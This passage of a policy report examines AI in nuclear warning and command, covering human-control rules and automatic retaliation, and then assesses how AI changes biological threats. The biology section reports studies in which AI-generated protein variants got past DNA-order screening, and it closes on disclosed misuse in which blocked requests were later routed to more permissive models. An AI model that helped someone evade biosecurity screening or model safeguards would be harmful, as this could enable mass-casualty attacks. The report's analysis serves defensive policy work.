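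The evidence that models give unstable answers is more useful, because an adviser's answer should not change when it gets an extra instruction or is asked a second time. This instability is also a reason to distrust any claim that a model is safe because it behaved well in one test. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 looked almost passive.

Some supporters of military AI accept much of this but still want to use the models for a narrower purpose. Peters (2026), of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, argues in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* that people must make the decision but that a model could help planners see how a rival might respond. He imagines the United States destroying a Chinese naval base on Hainan island with conventional weapons. The model might give a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on American bases, a 20%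 chance of no response, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat this as one input among several. Peters says that if a model can predict such responses better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use it.

That condition is very hard to test. As a statistical rule of thumb, if something has not happened in *n* independent trials, one can be about 95% confident that its true rate is below 3/n. To support the claim that the chance was no more than 2%, planners would need about 150 comparable attacks, none of them followed by a strike on Hawaii, and no comparable attacks have occurred. Running the model thousands of times would not supply this evidence, because it measures how often the model gives an answer, not how often China would act on it.

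Payne's games offer a small test of how well models predict an opponent's moves. The models' forecasts were often good in the open-ended games, but they were worst when accuracy mattered most. In one game with a deadline, Claude Sonnet 4 was well ahead on the eleventh of twelve turns and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakness. It forecast a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic strike and won.

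Peters has a stronger case if planners use a model to suggest possibilities instead of estimating odds. A model can suggest a Chinese response that planners have not considered, and specialists can then judge whether it is plausible. Payne also sees value in simulation, but only if researchers first establish where models reason like humans and where they don't. Models can play thousands of games that would be impossible or far too expensive to run with people. Most of this work can happen in peacetime, when a bad suggestion wastes little time. In a crisis, a precise figure such as 2% could give a frightened leader more confidence than the evidence supports.

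### Admitting, restricting or refusing a component

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that officials judge AI components under a standard framework based on three kinds of test. Evaluators would measure how often a system confabulates when given data like those it would process in service. They would watch real operators use it while tired, distracted or under pressure, to see whether they still question it. They would also stage attacks on it, since an intruder might corrupt its training data or its inputs. STRATCOM, the Pentagon's research and policy offices and the agency responsible for warheads would write the framework. STRATCOM and the Pentagon's AI office would then apply it.

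The tests with tired operators are the most valuable part of the proposal, because they would supply the evidence on automation bias that nuclear forces lack. But the proposal sets no pass marks and barely covers components that fail together, which could be the worst kind of error, based on the warning calculation. STRATCOM would help test systems it wants to use, so someone outside the command should check the results, perhaps through the fail-safe reviews that Congress already orders.

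Testing alone cannot show that joint false alarms are rare enough. By the same rule of thumb, evaluators would need about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without one to be confident that they happen on fewer than one day in 10,000. Recorded and simulated data can speed up testing, but they will mostly resemble events that someone has already seen or imagined, and the 1983 alarm came from an event that nobody had prepared for. A safe design therefore has to assume that the AI will sometimes be wrong and give people another way to find out when it is.

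For each component, officials could ask whether someone can check its output in the time available, using information that has not passed through the same software. They should also know which other components share its model or training data, and whether crews can keep working if they switch it off. The table applies these criteria to the jobs discussed above.

| Component | Decision | Conditions |
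|---|---|---|
| Maintenance forecasts | Admit | Engineers can inspect the equipment before acting |
| Training simulators | Admit | No connection to live warning displays |
| Sensor filters and fault detectors | Restrict | Crews still see the unfiltered reports, and satellites and radars use separately developed software |
| Fused warning picture | Restrict | It appears beside the separate sensor reports and never counts as a second source |
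| Intelligence summaries | Restrict | Each statement links to a report, disagreements stay in, and an analyst who has read the originals briefs the president |
| Forecasts of a rival's response | Admit in peacetime planning, restrict in a crisis | Planners ask several times, record how far the answers differ and do not present them as odds |
| Message routing | Restrict | The software cannot change who receives a message or joins a conference, and the older route still works |
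| Threat assessments or launch recommendations that nobody can check in time | Refuse | None |

Restrictions on AI have drawbacks. Separate software for satellites and radars means paying two development teams, and a crew that has to look at raw data as well as the fused picture will take longer. Refusing AI altogether could also be dangerous. Analysts may be unable to keep up with the growing volume of sensor data, and a tired person, too, can miss a real launch or imagine one. A filter that removes obvious false tracks could give the president an extra minute, provided the crew does not need that minute to check the filter.

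Approval should also lapse whenever a supplier changes the model. A new version may be better on average but still make errors the crew has not learned to expect, so STRATCOM would have to repeat the tests with operators before putting it into service.

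## Writing the rule on human control of nuclear weapons

Before officials allow an AI component into a warning centre, they need a rule stating which decisions people must make. American officials and lawmakers have written several versions since 2022, which differ in scope and legal force.

### What the United States has promised

The Biden administration made the broadest promise in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. It promised to keep a human in the loop at every step "critical to informing and executing" a decision to start or end nuclear use, according to Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*. The word "informing" extends the promise from the launch order to the warnings and advice behind it. But a posture review is executive policy, which a later president can replace without asking Congress.

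The Trump administration made a similar promise in May 2026, when it told the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference that a human would stay in the loop "in all cases". The promise is a political statement and adds nothing to the treaty's legal obligations. The conference ended without an agreed outcome document, according to Perry World House, so the other members did not adopt the promise as a shared commitment.

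Congress put its own version of the rule in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, reproduced in *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI law. The section is headed "Sense of Congress", the usual label for a non-binding opinion, but its second part states a US policy that AI should not compromise how weapons work, the checks that an order is genuine, or the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". The section sets no penalty and assigns no office to enforce it. It also covers less than the posture review, because it protects how a president's decision is carried out but not the information behind the decision.

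Encode, a campaign group that helped to draft the section, says in its press release *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the section lets AI assist early warning while people keep "final authorization". Congress did welcome the "considered use" of AI in warning networks. But the claim about authorisation goes further than the text, which covers only what happens after a president has made a decision.

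Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft bill for fiscal 2027 would ban AI and autonomous systems from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties sought the same ban in 2023. The draft would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand also wanted to ban.

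Gillibrand's separate bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), also treats any AI used for nuclear target selection or launch as "high-consequence". An under secretary of defense, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs or someone more senior would have to approve such a system in writing. Before approval, the Pentagon would have to test the system under realistic conditions, record its known failures and prepare a fallback. Congress would normally get 15 days' notice.

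The committee approved its own draft by 18 votes to 9, with Gillibrand among the opponents, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (S. 4784)*. The House passed its version on 22 July, and the committee's leaders released a negotiated text on 8 December, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026). Negotiators can drop or rewrite a committee's language, so the ban will bind the Pentagon only if it is in the act the president signs.

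Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's instruction on autonomous weapons, has a looser standard, requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites a congressional researcher's explanation that a person may assess the situation and deploy a weapon, which can then operate by itself. That standard would be far too weak for nuclear forces, because a leader who switched on an automatic retaliation system during a crisis would arguably have exercised human judgement.

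On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national-security memorandum on AI that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026). He ordered the department to adopt advanced AI faster while keeping it controllable and accountable, aims that can conflict. In January Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, had told the department that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what its users intend.

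### What other governments have said

The other nuclear-armed states have mostly issued short statements of principle. Britain promises human political control, which at least indicates that the human is a minister. France relies on its 2022 joint paper with Britain and the United States, in which the commitment to human control also covers actions that inform a decision.

Russia's statement that human judgement plays a decisive role describes present practice and does not rule out more automation. Pakistan wants every nuclear-armed state to endorse human control of nuclear use.

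India has also promised human control, though Saalman finds its officials reluctant to discuss AI in nuclear systems. An Indian government statement from 2003 is more precise than most of the newer promises, which don't specify who would exercise that control. It makes a Political Council, chaired by the prime minister, the only body that can authorise nuclear use, and provides for alternative chains of command for retaliation.

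China's wording has changed more than once. In 2021 China told the United Nations that "relevant weapon systems" must be under human control, without saying which systems were relevant. In 2024 it agreed with the United States on wording that explicitly covered nuclear weapons, but its white paper of November 2025 returned to "relevant weapons systems". Beijing may think it obvious that these include nuclear weapons, or it may want more freedom. Sixty-three countries have endorsed the 2024 Blueprint for Action on military AI, which supports human control of nuclear use, but China and India have not.

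The dealings between the American and Chinese leaders need particular care, because officials have described more than the two governments have written down.

| Date | Form | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Written American summary of a meeting between Biden and Xi | Both affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| September 2026 | Written Chinese list of understandings between Trump and Xi | An AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, but nothing on control of nuclear weapons |
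| November 2026 | Television interview with Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary | Trump and Xi agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI |

The September list comes from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), and Bessent's account comes from AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) that the agreement Bessent described did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

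Bessent's version is broader than the 2024 text because it covers every major military operation, but it is weaker because an officer who merely forwards a machine's order counts as "involved". Doctrine writers should treat the 2024 sentence as the existing commitment, and the 2026 interview as a sign that the two leaders might be willing to put a new commitment in writing.

### Which decision, and which human

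"Human in the loop" leaves open which decision the human makes. The table compares the main American texts and the 2024 summary.

| Text | Starting nuclear use | Ending it | Choosing targets | Judging a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posture review, 2022 | Yes | Yes | If critical to the decision | If critical to the decision |
| Policy statement in the fiscal 2025 act | Only carrying out the order | Unclear | No | No |
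| Senate committee draft, fiscal 2027 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Biden–Xi summary, 2024 | Yes | No | No | No |

The rule should cover ending nuclear use, because a war could continue by accident. If leaders agreed a ceasefire, they would need to stop any launches that software had already scheduled. But requiring a person's approval for every stop could itself cause deaths. It would be safer to let anyone in the chain of command pause an automated sequence and let only the president restart it, provided an enemy could not trigger the pause to block a genuine order.

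The phrase also does not specify who the human is. Several people take part in a launch decision, and they have very different chances of catching a mistake. The times below are based on Blair's reconstruction of an attack by Russian land-based missiles.

| Person | Decision | Time available | What they can check without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning crew | Is the signal real? | About 3 minutes | Unprocessed sensor data and calls to the sensor sites |
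| STRATCOM commander | What should the president hear? | About 1 minute for the briefing | What the warning crews report |
| President | Should the United States fire? | About 7 minutes | Advisers' answers, perhaps a hotline call |
| Launch crew | Is the order genuine? | About 2 minutes | The codes in their safe |

The launch crew would satisfy a simple requirement for a human in the loop, but they cannot judge whether the reason for an order is sound. The president can judge the reason but depends on other people for nearly all the facts. The warning crew are best placed to catch a technical error, as long as they still see the original data. A useful rule therefore has to assign each decision to a role and specify what the person in that role must be able to see.

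A rule can also try to give people more time to decide whether to launch. The Senate committee's draft bill, however, would reserve that decision for people while helping to keep the time they have for it very short. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that the bill reinforces an existing ban on lowering the alert level of American ICBMs. Supporters of high alert think it strengthens deterrence.

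### Three drafts and one misleading summary

The three drafts below run from narrow to broad. Each includes the requirements of the one before it.

| Version | Draft text |
|---|---|
| Narrow | No automated system may decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Only the president or a lawful successor may order nuclear use, and people must carry out the order. |
| Middle | A named official must also approve every choice of nuclear target, every finding that an attack is under way and every decision to resume nuclear use after a pause. That official must have the power to reject a system's output. |
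| Broad | No one may present an AI output to the president as evidence of an attack until a named officer has checked it against sources that did not pass through the same system. The briefer must report disagreements and identify anything unchecked. Officers may not count an unchecked output as confirmation. |

All three refer to automated systems where possible, because a timer wired to a few sensors could launch missiles without containing any AI.

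Suppose a rival is holding a large missile exercise during a crisis. A language model summarises 400 intelligence reports and rates an attack today as quite likely. The summary is clear and cites real reports, but it leaves out two analysts who recognised the activity as an exercise. An hour later, an infrared satellite gives a false warning of a launch.

The illustrative sensor figures from the section on warning show how much damage the summary could do. Suppose a proper reading of the reports supports a 1 in 10,000 chance of attack that day, but the summary convinces the president that the chance is 1 in 100. After the satellite alarm, the president should put the chance of a real attack at 9%, but would instead put it at 91%. A leader who expected to lose most of the country's weapons by waiting would fire if they believed the chance of a real attack was above 67%.

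If the president ordered a launch, everyone involved would have complied with the narrow rule, because people would have made the decision and turned the keys. Officials could truthfully say that no machine had started the war.

The middle rule lets the commander object. But a commander who has read the same summary and has no separate evidence would have little basis for objecting, and automation bias makes agreement more likely. The rule might still help if the named official knew enough about the exercise to doubt the conclusion. It would also establish who was responsible, though that would be of little use after a nuclear war.

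The broad rule would give people two chances to catch the mistake. When the model produced the summary, an officer would have to compare it with the reports, and would have an hour to find the missing analysts. If nobody had checked it before the alarm, the briefer would have to tell the president that the summary was unchecked and that only one sensor had reported a launch. The president might then wait for the ground radars. If they detected nothing when the missiles should have been in view, the chance of a real attack would fall to about 0.1%. Even a president who still believed the summary would put it at only 9%.

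Waiting for the radar check would use up much of the president's time to decide, and missiles from a submarine near the coast might arrive before the check was complete. AI might also find a genuine sign of attack that analysts could not confirm in time, and the briefer would then have to describe it as unconfirmed. The United States can accept these risks more easily than most states because its submarines could retaliate later.

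A member of the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) proposed an amendment with a simpler safeguard. It would require AI recommendations either to be understandable to people or to carry a visible "black box" label, meaning that nobody can inspect the system's reasoning. The label would be quick and easy to apply. But the summary in this scenario was understandable, so it would not have needed the label.

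The narrow rule is best suited to a statute because it is short and unlikely to go out of date. The broad rule belongs in a presidential directive and in STRATCOM's instructions, which officials can revise as they learn how the systems fail. The broad rule can control what officers present as evidence, though it cannot stop a president from acting on a hunch.

Congress has already ordered work that could support such a rule, according to Basumallik and colleagues. A Pentagon steering committee must report by 31 January 2027 on advanced AI, including safeguards for human decision-making. The department must also assess its major AI systems by January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, which could exclude a tool used by a few nuclear warning crews. The Pentagon should assess such tools however few people use them.

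### The argument for automatic retaliation

All three drafts would forbid a fully automatic response to a nuclear attack. Some strategists think such a ban would be a mistake. An enemy might hope to stop the surviving missiles from being launched by killing the president and the successors before any of them could give an order, and automatic retaliation would remove that hope.

Suppose an attacker thinks it has a 60% chance of killing the leaders before they can order retaliation, and a 90% chance of facing retaliation if the leaders survive. Without an automatic system, the chance of retaliation is 36%. If an automatic system would respond in 95% of the cases where the leaders died, the total rises to 93%. Leaders who trusted such a system would also have less reason to fire on an uncertain warning, because their deaths would no longer prevent a response.

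The Soviet Union deployed a partly automatic nuclear launch system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes a system that watched for a nuclear attack on Soviet territory and, if it could not reach the leadership, passed launch authority to the lower-ranking official who operated it. A person therefore remained in the loop, but would have been cut off from the leadership and had to act on what the system reported. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs its own dead hand to deter an attack on Washington.

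The main objection is that such a system could start the war it was supposed to prevent. If an accidental launch would be as bad as a deliberate attack, an automatic system makes sense only when

e < b₀ − b₁

where e is its chance of launching by mistake in a year, b₀ is the yearly chance of an attack without it, and b₁ is the chance with it. If it halved the yearly risk of attack from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, its own error rate would have to be below 1 in 2,000. By the rule of thumb for events that have never happened, engineers would need about 6,000 years of operation without a false launch to be 95% confident of that. Simulations could add experience, but only of failures that someone had thought to simulate.

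If an automated system launched missiles in response to a false alarm, an operator who discovered the error a minute later could not recall them. The false alarms of 1979 and 1983 ended safely because people checked other sensors or doubted what the computers reported. A system that also required a loss of contact with leaders before launching would have had some protection against those alarms. But a cyberattack or a power failure might cut communications during a false alarm.

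Leaders who fear a surprise attack can also arrange in advance for people to take over. India has alternative chains of command, and British prime ministers leave sealed letters on the country's missile submarines with instructions for the commanders if an attack destroys the government. An officer might act without authority under these arrangements, but an officer can also wait, look for other evidence and decide that something is wrong.

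### Automation as a threat

Schwartz and Horowitz are more worried about states that might use automation to coerce others. Perimeter was defensive, since it was meant to retaliate for an attack on the Soviet Union. A state might instead invade a neighbour and announce that its computers would launch nuclear weapons if anyone came to the neighbour's aid.

Ordinary nuclear threats of this kind are hard to believe because carrying them out would be suicidal if the other side can retaliate, and because leaders face a strong norm against using nuclear weapons. Automation could make such threats more credible by appearing to take the choice away from the leader.

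In a simple model, a country stays out of the war if

q × H > V

where q is the chance it sees of the threat being carried out, H is the harm it would suffer, and V is the value it places on helping. If H is 100 and V is 5, the country stays out once q exceeds 5%. It might intervene when a leader's threat seems only 2% likely to be real. If it thought there was even one chance in ten that an automatic system existed and would certainly fire, it would stay out. The threatening state would not need to prove much to change its opponent's mind.

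Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea in a survey experiment with British members of parliament and the general public. In the scenario, Russia invaded Estonia and threatened NATO countries with a nuclear attack if they came to its aid. Respondents found the threat more credible when Russia had automated it, and they were more willing to back down. The result is harder to dismiss because real politicians took part. Still, a politician risks nothing by answering a survey, whereas abandoning an ally could destroy NATO. Respondents were also told about the automation, while real leaders would have to decide whether to believe it existed.

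An automated threat against "NATO intervention" would also be harder to build safely than Perimeter, because intervention is a political category. Instruments cannot detect it as they can the light, shock waves and radiation from a nuclear explosion. Software might have to decide whether a medical convoy, a spy plane or a cyberattack counted as intervention, and an opponent could test the limit with small steps. If the invading state left doubtful cases to a person, it would lose much of the credibility it had gained from automation.

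Opponents would also react to the threat, perhaps by trying to disable the system, which could look like the start of an attack, or by building their own. Two automatic systems could then respond to each other's mistakes before either government understood what was happening. Schwartz and Horowitz themselves call such systems incredibly dangerous. Their evidence is a good reason to expect that some leader will be tempted to build one, and therefore to agree on a ban before anyone does.

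### What a pledge can do without inspectors

Satellite images cannot confirm that a person controls a missile, because a launcher looks the same whether its order comes from a president or from software. Engineers could also change the software after an inspection. Governments have good reason to keep inspectors out of their command networks, since what the inspectors learned would help an enemy attack those networks. An inspector who got in might see an officer approve every alert without learning whether the officer ever checked one. Saalman adds that China publishes much less than the United States about its command system, so it is hard for outsiders to tell at which stages its promise of human control would apply.

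Perry World House is more hopeful about agreements on AI and nuclear weapons. Armed forces absorb AI slowly, so an agreement could stay relevant for years. Much military AI also has commercial origins, so some of its standards and tests are already public. Two governments could therefore promise to apply a published test to their warning software without revealing the software. That would not prove compliance, but it would give each side specific questions to ask the other.

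A global treaty looks unlikely for now. In November 2026 Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). National rules are easier to adopt, and a government can check its own compliance. The Senate Armed Services Committee says its draft would create a central repository for reports of AI incidents. According to the Arms Control Association, the systems covered by the draft would also have to record how they selected targets. The Pentagon's testing office would judge whether the systems worked in realistic conditions, but the administration has proposed cutting its budget by two thirds.

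Even if a pledge can't be verified, officers can use it to judge which orders would break policy, and contractors can see which products the government will not buy. Most leaders would have reason to keep it, because few would want to hand their most important decision to a machine. The exception is a leader who expects to die in a first strike, so better protection for leaders and their communications would make a pledge easier to keep.

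A pledge would be most useful against the kind of coercion Schwartz and Horowitz describe. An automated threat works only if the other side knows about it, so a state that used one would have to break its promise in public. Other governments could agree beforehand how they would respond, for instance with sanctions or by refusing to negotiate while the system was running. Hidden automation in a warning centre would be much harder to expose. The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to set up could help with this, if they allowed it to carry questions about nuclear warning systems and staffed both ends with people who could answer within minutes.

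## Assessing how AI changes the biological threat

Rules on human control bind governments that own weapons and intend to keep their promises, but anyone preparing a biological attack is already breaking the law. Officials therefore have to assess who might attempt an attack, what stops them now, and how far AI could remove those obstacles. The public evidence is better than it is for submarines or warning systems, because researchers can give volunteers an AI model and count how many succeed at a laboratory task. But the results conflict, and many concern models that are now out of date.

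### Capability, intent and three kinds of attacker

In March 2026 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, held a workshop on biological threats for officials, officers, academics and company scientists. Participants defined a threat as capability combined with intent, according to *Biosecurity 2026*, by Buchanan, Graham and colleagues (2026). By this definition, a university virology department is not a threat because it doesn't intend to hurt anyone, and neither is someone who writes threatening letters but lacks the means to act on them.

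AI mostly affects capability. It could also increase the number of attempts, since a person who had dismissed the idea as impossible might reconsider.

| Attacker | Barriers AI may lower | Barriers AI leaves | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone novice | Knowledge, and troubleshooting when an experiment fails | Hands-on skill, materials, production, delivery | Very rare, and nobody can count the people who have it |
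| Organised group | Troubleshooting, gaps between its members' specialities, some design | Production in quantity, storage, transport, delivery, secrecy | Most groups want visible attacks that they can claim |
| State programme | Design, and the time that analysis and planning take | Realistic testing, control of the effects, concealment | Varies by government and is mostly secret |

AI may help people with some university biology more than it helps a lone novice, according to a research review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). The novice has more to learn, but people with some training can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

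An organised group can divide the work and buy equipment. The Livermore participants thought that some larger terrorist groups could probably develop biological weapons, but that almost none wanted to. Terrorists usually want a dramatic attack that everyone knows is theirs, but an outbreak is slow to appear and hard to claim. Apocalyptic groups are the exception, though participants considered them too few and too small to have the resources.

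The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but it tried and failed to make effective biological weapons before it attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995. Nobody knows whether better technical advice would have made its biological work succeed. But an AI troubleshooter would probably be most useful to a group like this, with willing members, some training and a problem it cannot solve.

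Of the possible attackers, states need the least instruction. The Livermore participants had little doubt that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea could make biological weapons if they chose to, and thought that Russia and North Korea probably held large stocks already. They were less sure about intent, except that North Korea would probably use such weapons in a large war with the South. Some doubted the official assessments because so little public information supports them. AI could give a state programme more designs to choose from. It might also let a smaller team do the work, leaving fewer people who could defect as Pasechnik did. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but a state mostly has to be deterred, according to a policy analysis described in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026).

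### Novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, and randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI alongside the internet, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet without AI.

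Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together model how scientists make a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks.

| Share completing the core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
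|---|---|---|
| Assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by specialists and experienced forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people with AI and five without it finished. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

They also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. Its best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. So the models of mid-2025 may have slightly hindered novices, made no difference or helped them a fair amount, but they probably did not transform what novices could do. The people with AI did get further than those without it, with more of them reaching each stage for 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers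 tracked. They also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

A second look at the records makes it less convincing that the result proves laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge (skill that people acquire by practice and cannot easily write down), as many readers concluded. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined one task in which participants had to choose materials on a computer before starting the practical work. The original analysis counted 56 participants with AI who had requested the right materials. Only 12 of them completed the task, which suggested that the other 44 had failed in the practical work.

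But many of the 56 had requested wrong materials as well as right ones, and their notebooks showed that they then used the wrong ones. Only 29 began their last attempt with a plan that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41%, compared with 21% in the original count. So 27 of the 44 apparent failures at the bench were failures of planning, and the AI models had often given bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

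The 41% figure may overstate how well novices perform, since those who chose correctly may also have been the most able. The re-analysis also covers only one task. Still, part of the barrier that people attributed to poor manual skill was a fault in the software, and developers have since fixed much of it.

A smaller trial at Los Alamos, another American nuclear weapons laboratory, also tested beginners, using ten employees with no laboratory experience. The half with AI did somewhat better, but the trial was too small to prove anything. According to the paper on the trial, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), skill is often a bigger obstacle than knowledge for an untrained person.

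### How far written tests predict laboratory success

Novices gain much more from AI when the work is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices worked on eight sets of biology problems and could spend up to 13 hours on the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they outperformed experts on three of the four sets that had expert results for comparison.

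The multiple of 4.16 sounds more alarming than the scores behind it. A commentary, *Novice Uplift?*, puts novices' accuracy at about 5% without AI and 17% with it, so those with AI still got most answers wrong. The multiple comes from a statistical model, so it differs from the ratio of these rounded scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, since a novice may not ask the right question or recognise a good answer.

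Other tests measure how well models troubleshoot, or work out why an experiment failed. In 2025 Jasper Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Specialists with internet access averaged about 22% on questions in their own fields. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%, which put it at the 94th percentile on this kind of test, according to Longterm Wiki's *Bioweapons*. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that leading models had become better at troubleshooting than biologists with doctorates.

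The newer GPT-5.3 Codex also scored about 44% on ProtocolQA, a test of finding faults in laboratory procedures, but the expert baseline on that test was 54%. Assessors should therefore ignore any score reported without a human comparison.

Model developers also test whether AI helps people plan an attack. In 2024 RAND concluded that the models of the time did not measurably change the risk. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists several studies from 2024 and 2025 that found no significant benefit, but reports that Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores by 2.53 in a later trial. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) In Anthropic's 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on plans for a catastrophic biological scenario with the model and 0.37 with only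 the internet. The assessors judged none of the plans fully workable.

Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between results on written tests and in the laboratory. Experts write the test questions in precise technical language that a novice would not use, and they can spot a wrong answer that a novice would follow. The volunteers may also not have used the models as effectively as they could have. Four in ten never uploaded a picture for the AI to examine, although a photograph can show details that a beginner is unable to describe. But people who used AI more did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

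The trial's researchers shared the common belief that most beginners would fail to grow cells, because the work depends on a trained eye and careful handling, yet 55% managed it without AI. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so a government that relies on inexperience for protection is taking a considerable risk. They and their co-authors draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, which is useful but cannot replace a trial.

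For now, officials should use written tests to decide which models need a closer look. A model that fails them is unlikely to help much in a laboratory, but one that passes may or may not. Laboratory trials are slow. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, six months after their trial's last session, and by then the models their volunteers had used were out of date.

### AI as designer and laboratory worker

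Language models mostly help people do what experts already can. Biological design tools might produce something new, and the best evidence so far concerns viruses that infect bacteria and are harmless to people. *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, by King, Driscoll and colleagues, published in *Science* in August 2026, describes complete viral genomes written by AI models trained on DNA. The team based the designs on a well-studied natural virus. According to CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society, they made nearly 300 of the designs, and 16 worked.

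Patrick Cai, a specialist in synthetic genomes at Manchester, called the work an important milestone in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, but noted that these genomes are relatively small. The result weakens the US National Academies' March 2025 conclusion that design tools could not yet create self-replicating pathogens from scratch. It does not overturn that conclusion, because the team started from a natural template and the viruses cannot infect people. The researchers also used a skilled laboratory to find the 16 designs that worked. A novice with the same software would have had no way to tell which of the many sequences were any good.

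In October 2025 a Microsoft team showed how AI design tools could weaken the screening of DNA orders. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues used AI to generate more than 70,000 variants of 72 known harmful proteins, then ran them through four screening programs that DNA suppliers use. Many got past. After the suppliers installed a patch, detection rose to about 97% for the variants that looked most likely to work, according to the EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons*.

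The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) overstates the evidence when it describes each redesigned protein as having retained its function. The Microsoft team estimated function with software and did not make the toxins. The finding is still serious, even though toxins cannot spread from person to person, because screening is one of the few checks between a design on a computer and a physical sample, and an attacker can generate new variants faster than suppliers can update their screening software.

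AI agents may soon make such tools easier to use. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, found that language models could carry out the first steps of using them, which could lower the expertise users need. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that agents let experts test many more designs. The agents' capabilities remain uneven. In the *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview wrote faultless instructions for a laboratory robot in all ten runs. The models did worst at getting round screening software, a task for which no published method exists.

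Robots could eventually replace some of the hands-on skill that novices lack. Scientists in Shanghai have built AutoDNA, a laboratory in which AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, notes that people still built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals, restocked it and intervened when equipment failed. Its demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, not cells or animals. AutoDNA is therefore weak evidence about what novices could do, but it shows that a user can request an experiment without knowing how to perform it.

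### Misuse that Anthropic disclosed

Evaluations show how a model could help an attacker, but not whether anyone is trying to use it that way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described five cases in which scientists had used its Claude models for biological research that could also support weapons development. To the company's knowledge, no private firm had published such evidence before. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries.

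| Case | What the user wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Help with a grant application to make a virus spread more easily and evade immunity, for work at a military institute | Filters blocked the requests, but later versions of the platform sent such requests to more permissive models |
| 2 | Planning and data analysis for work on how an animal virus adapts to mammals | Filters confined the researcher to older, weaker models, which gave mostly clerical help |
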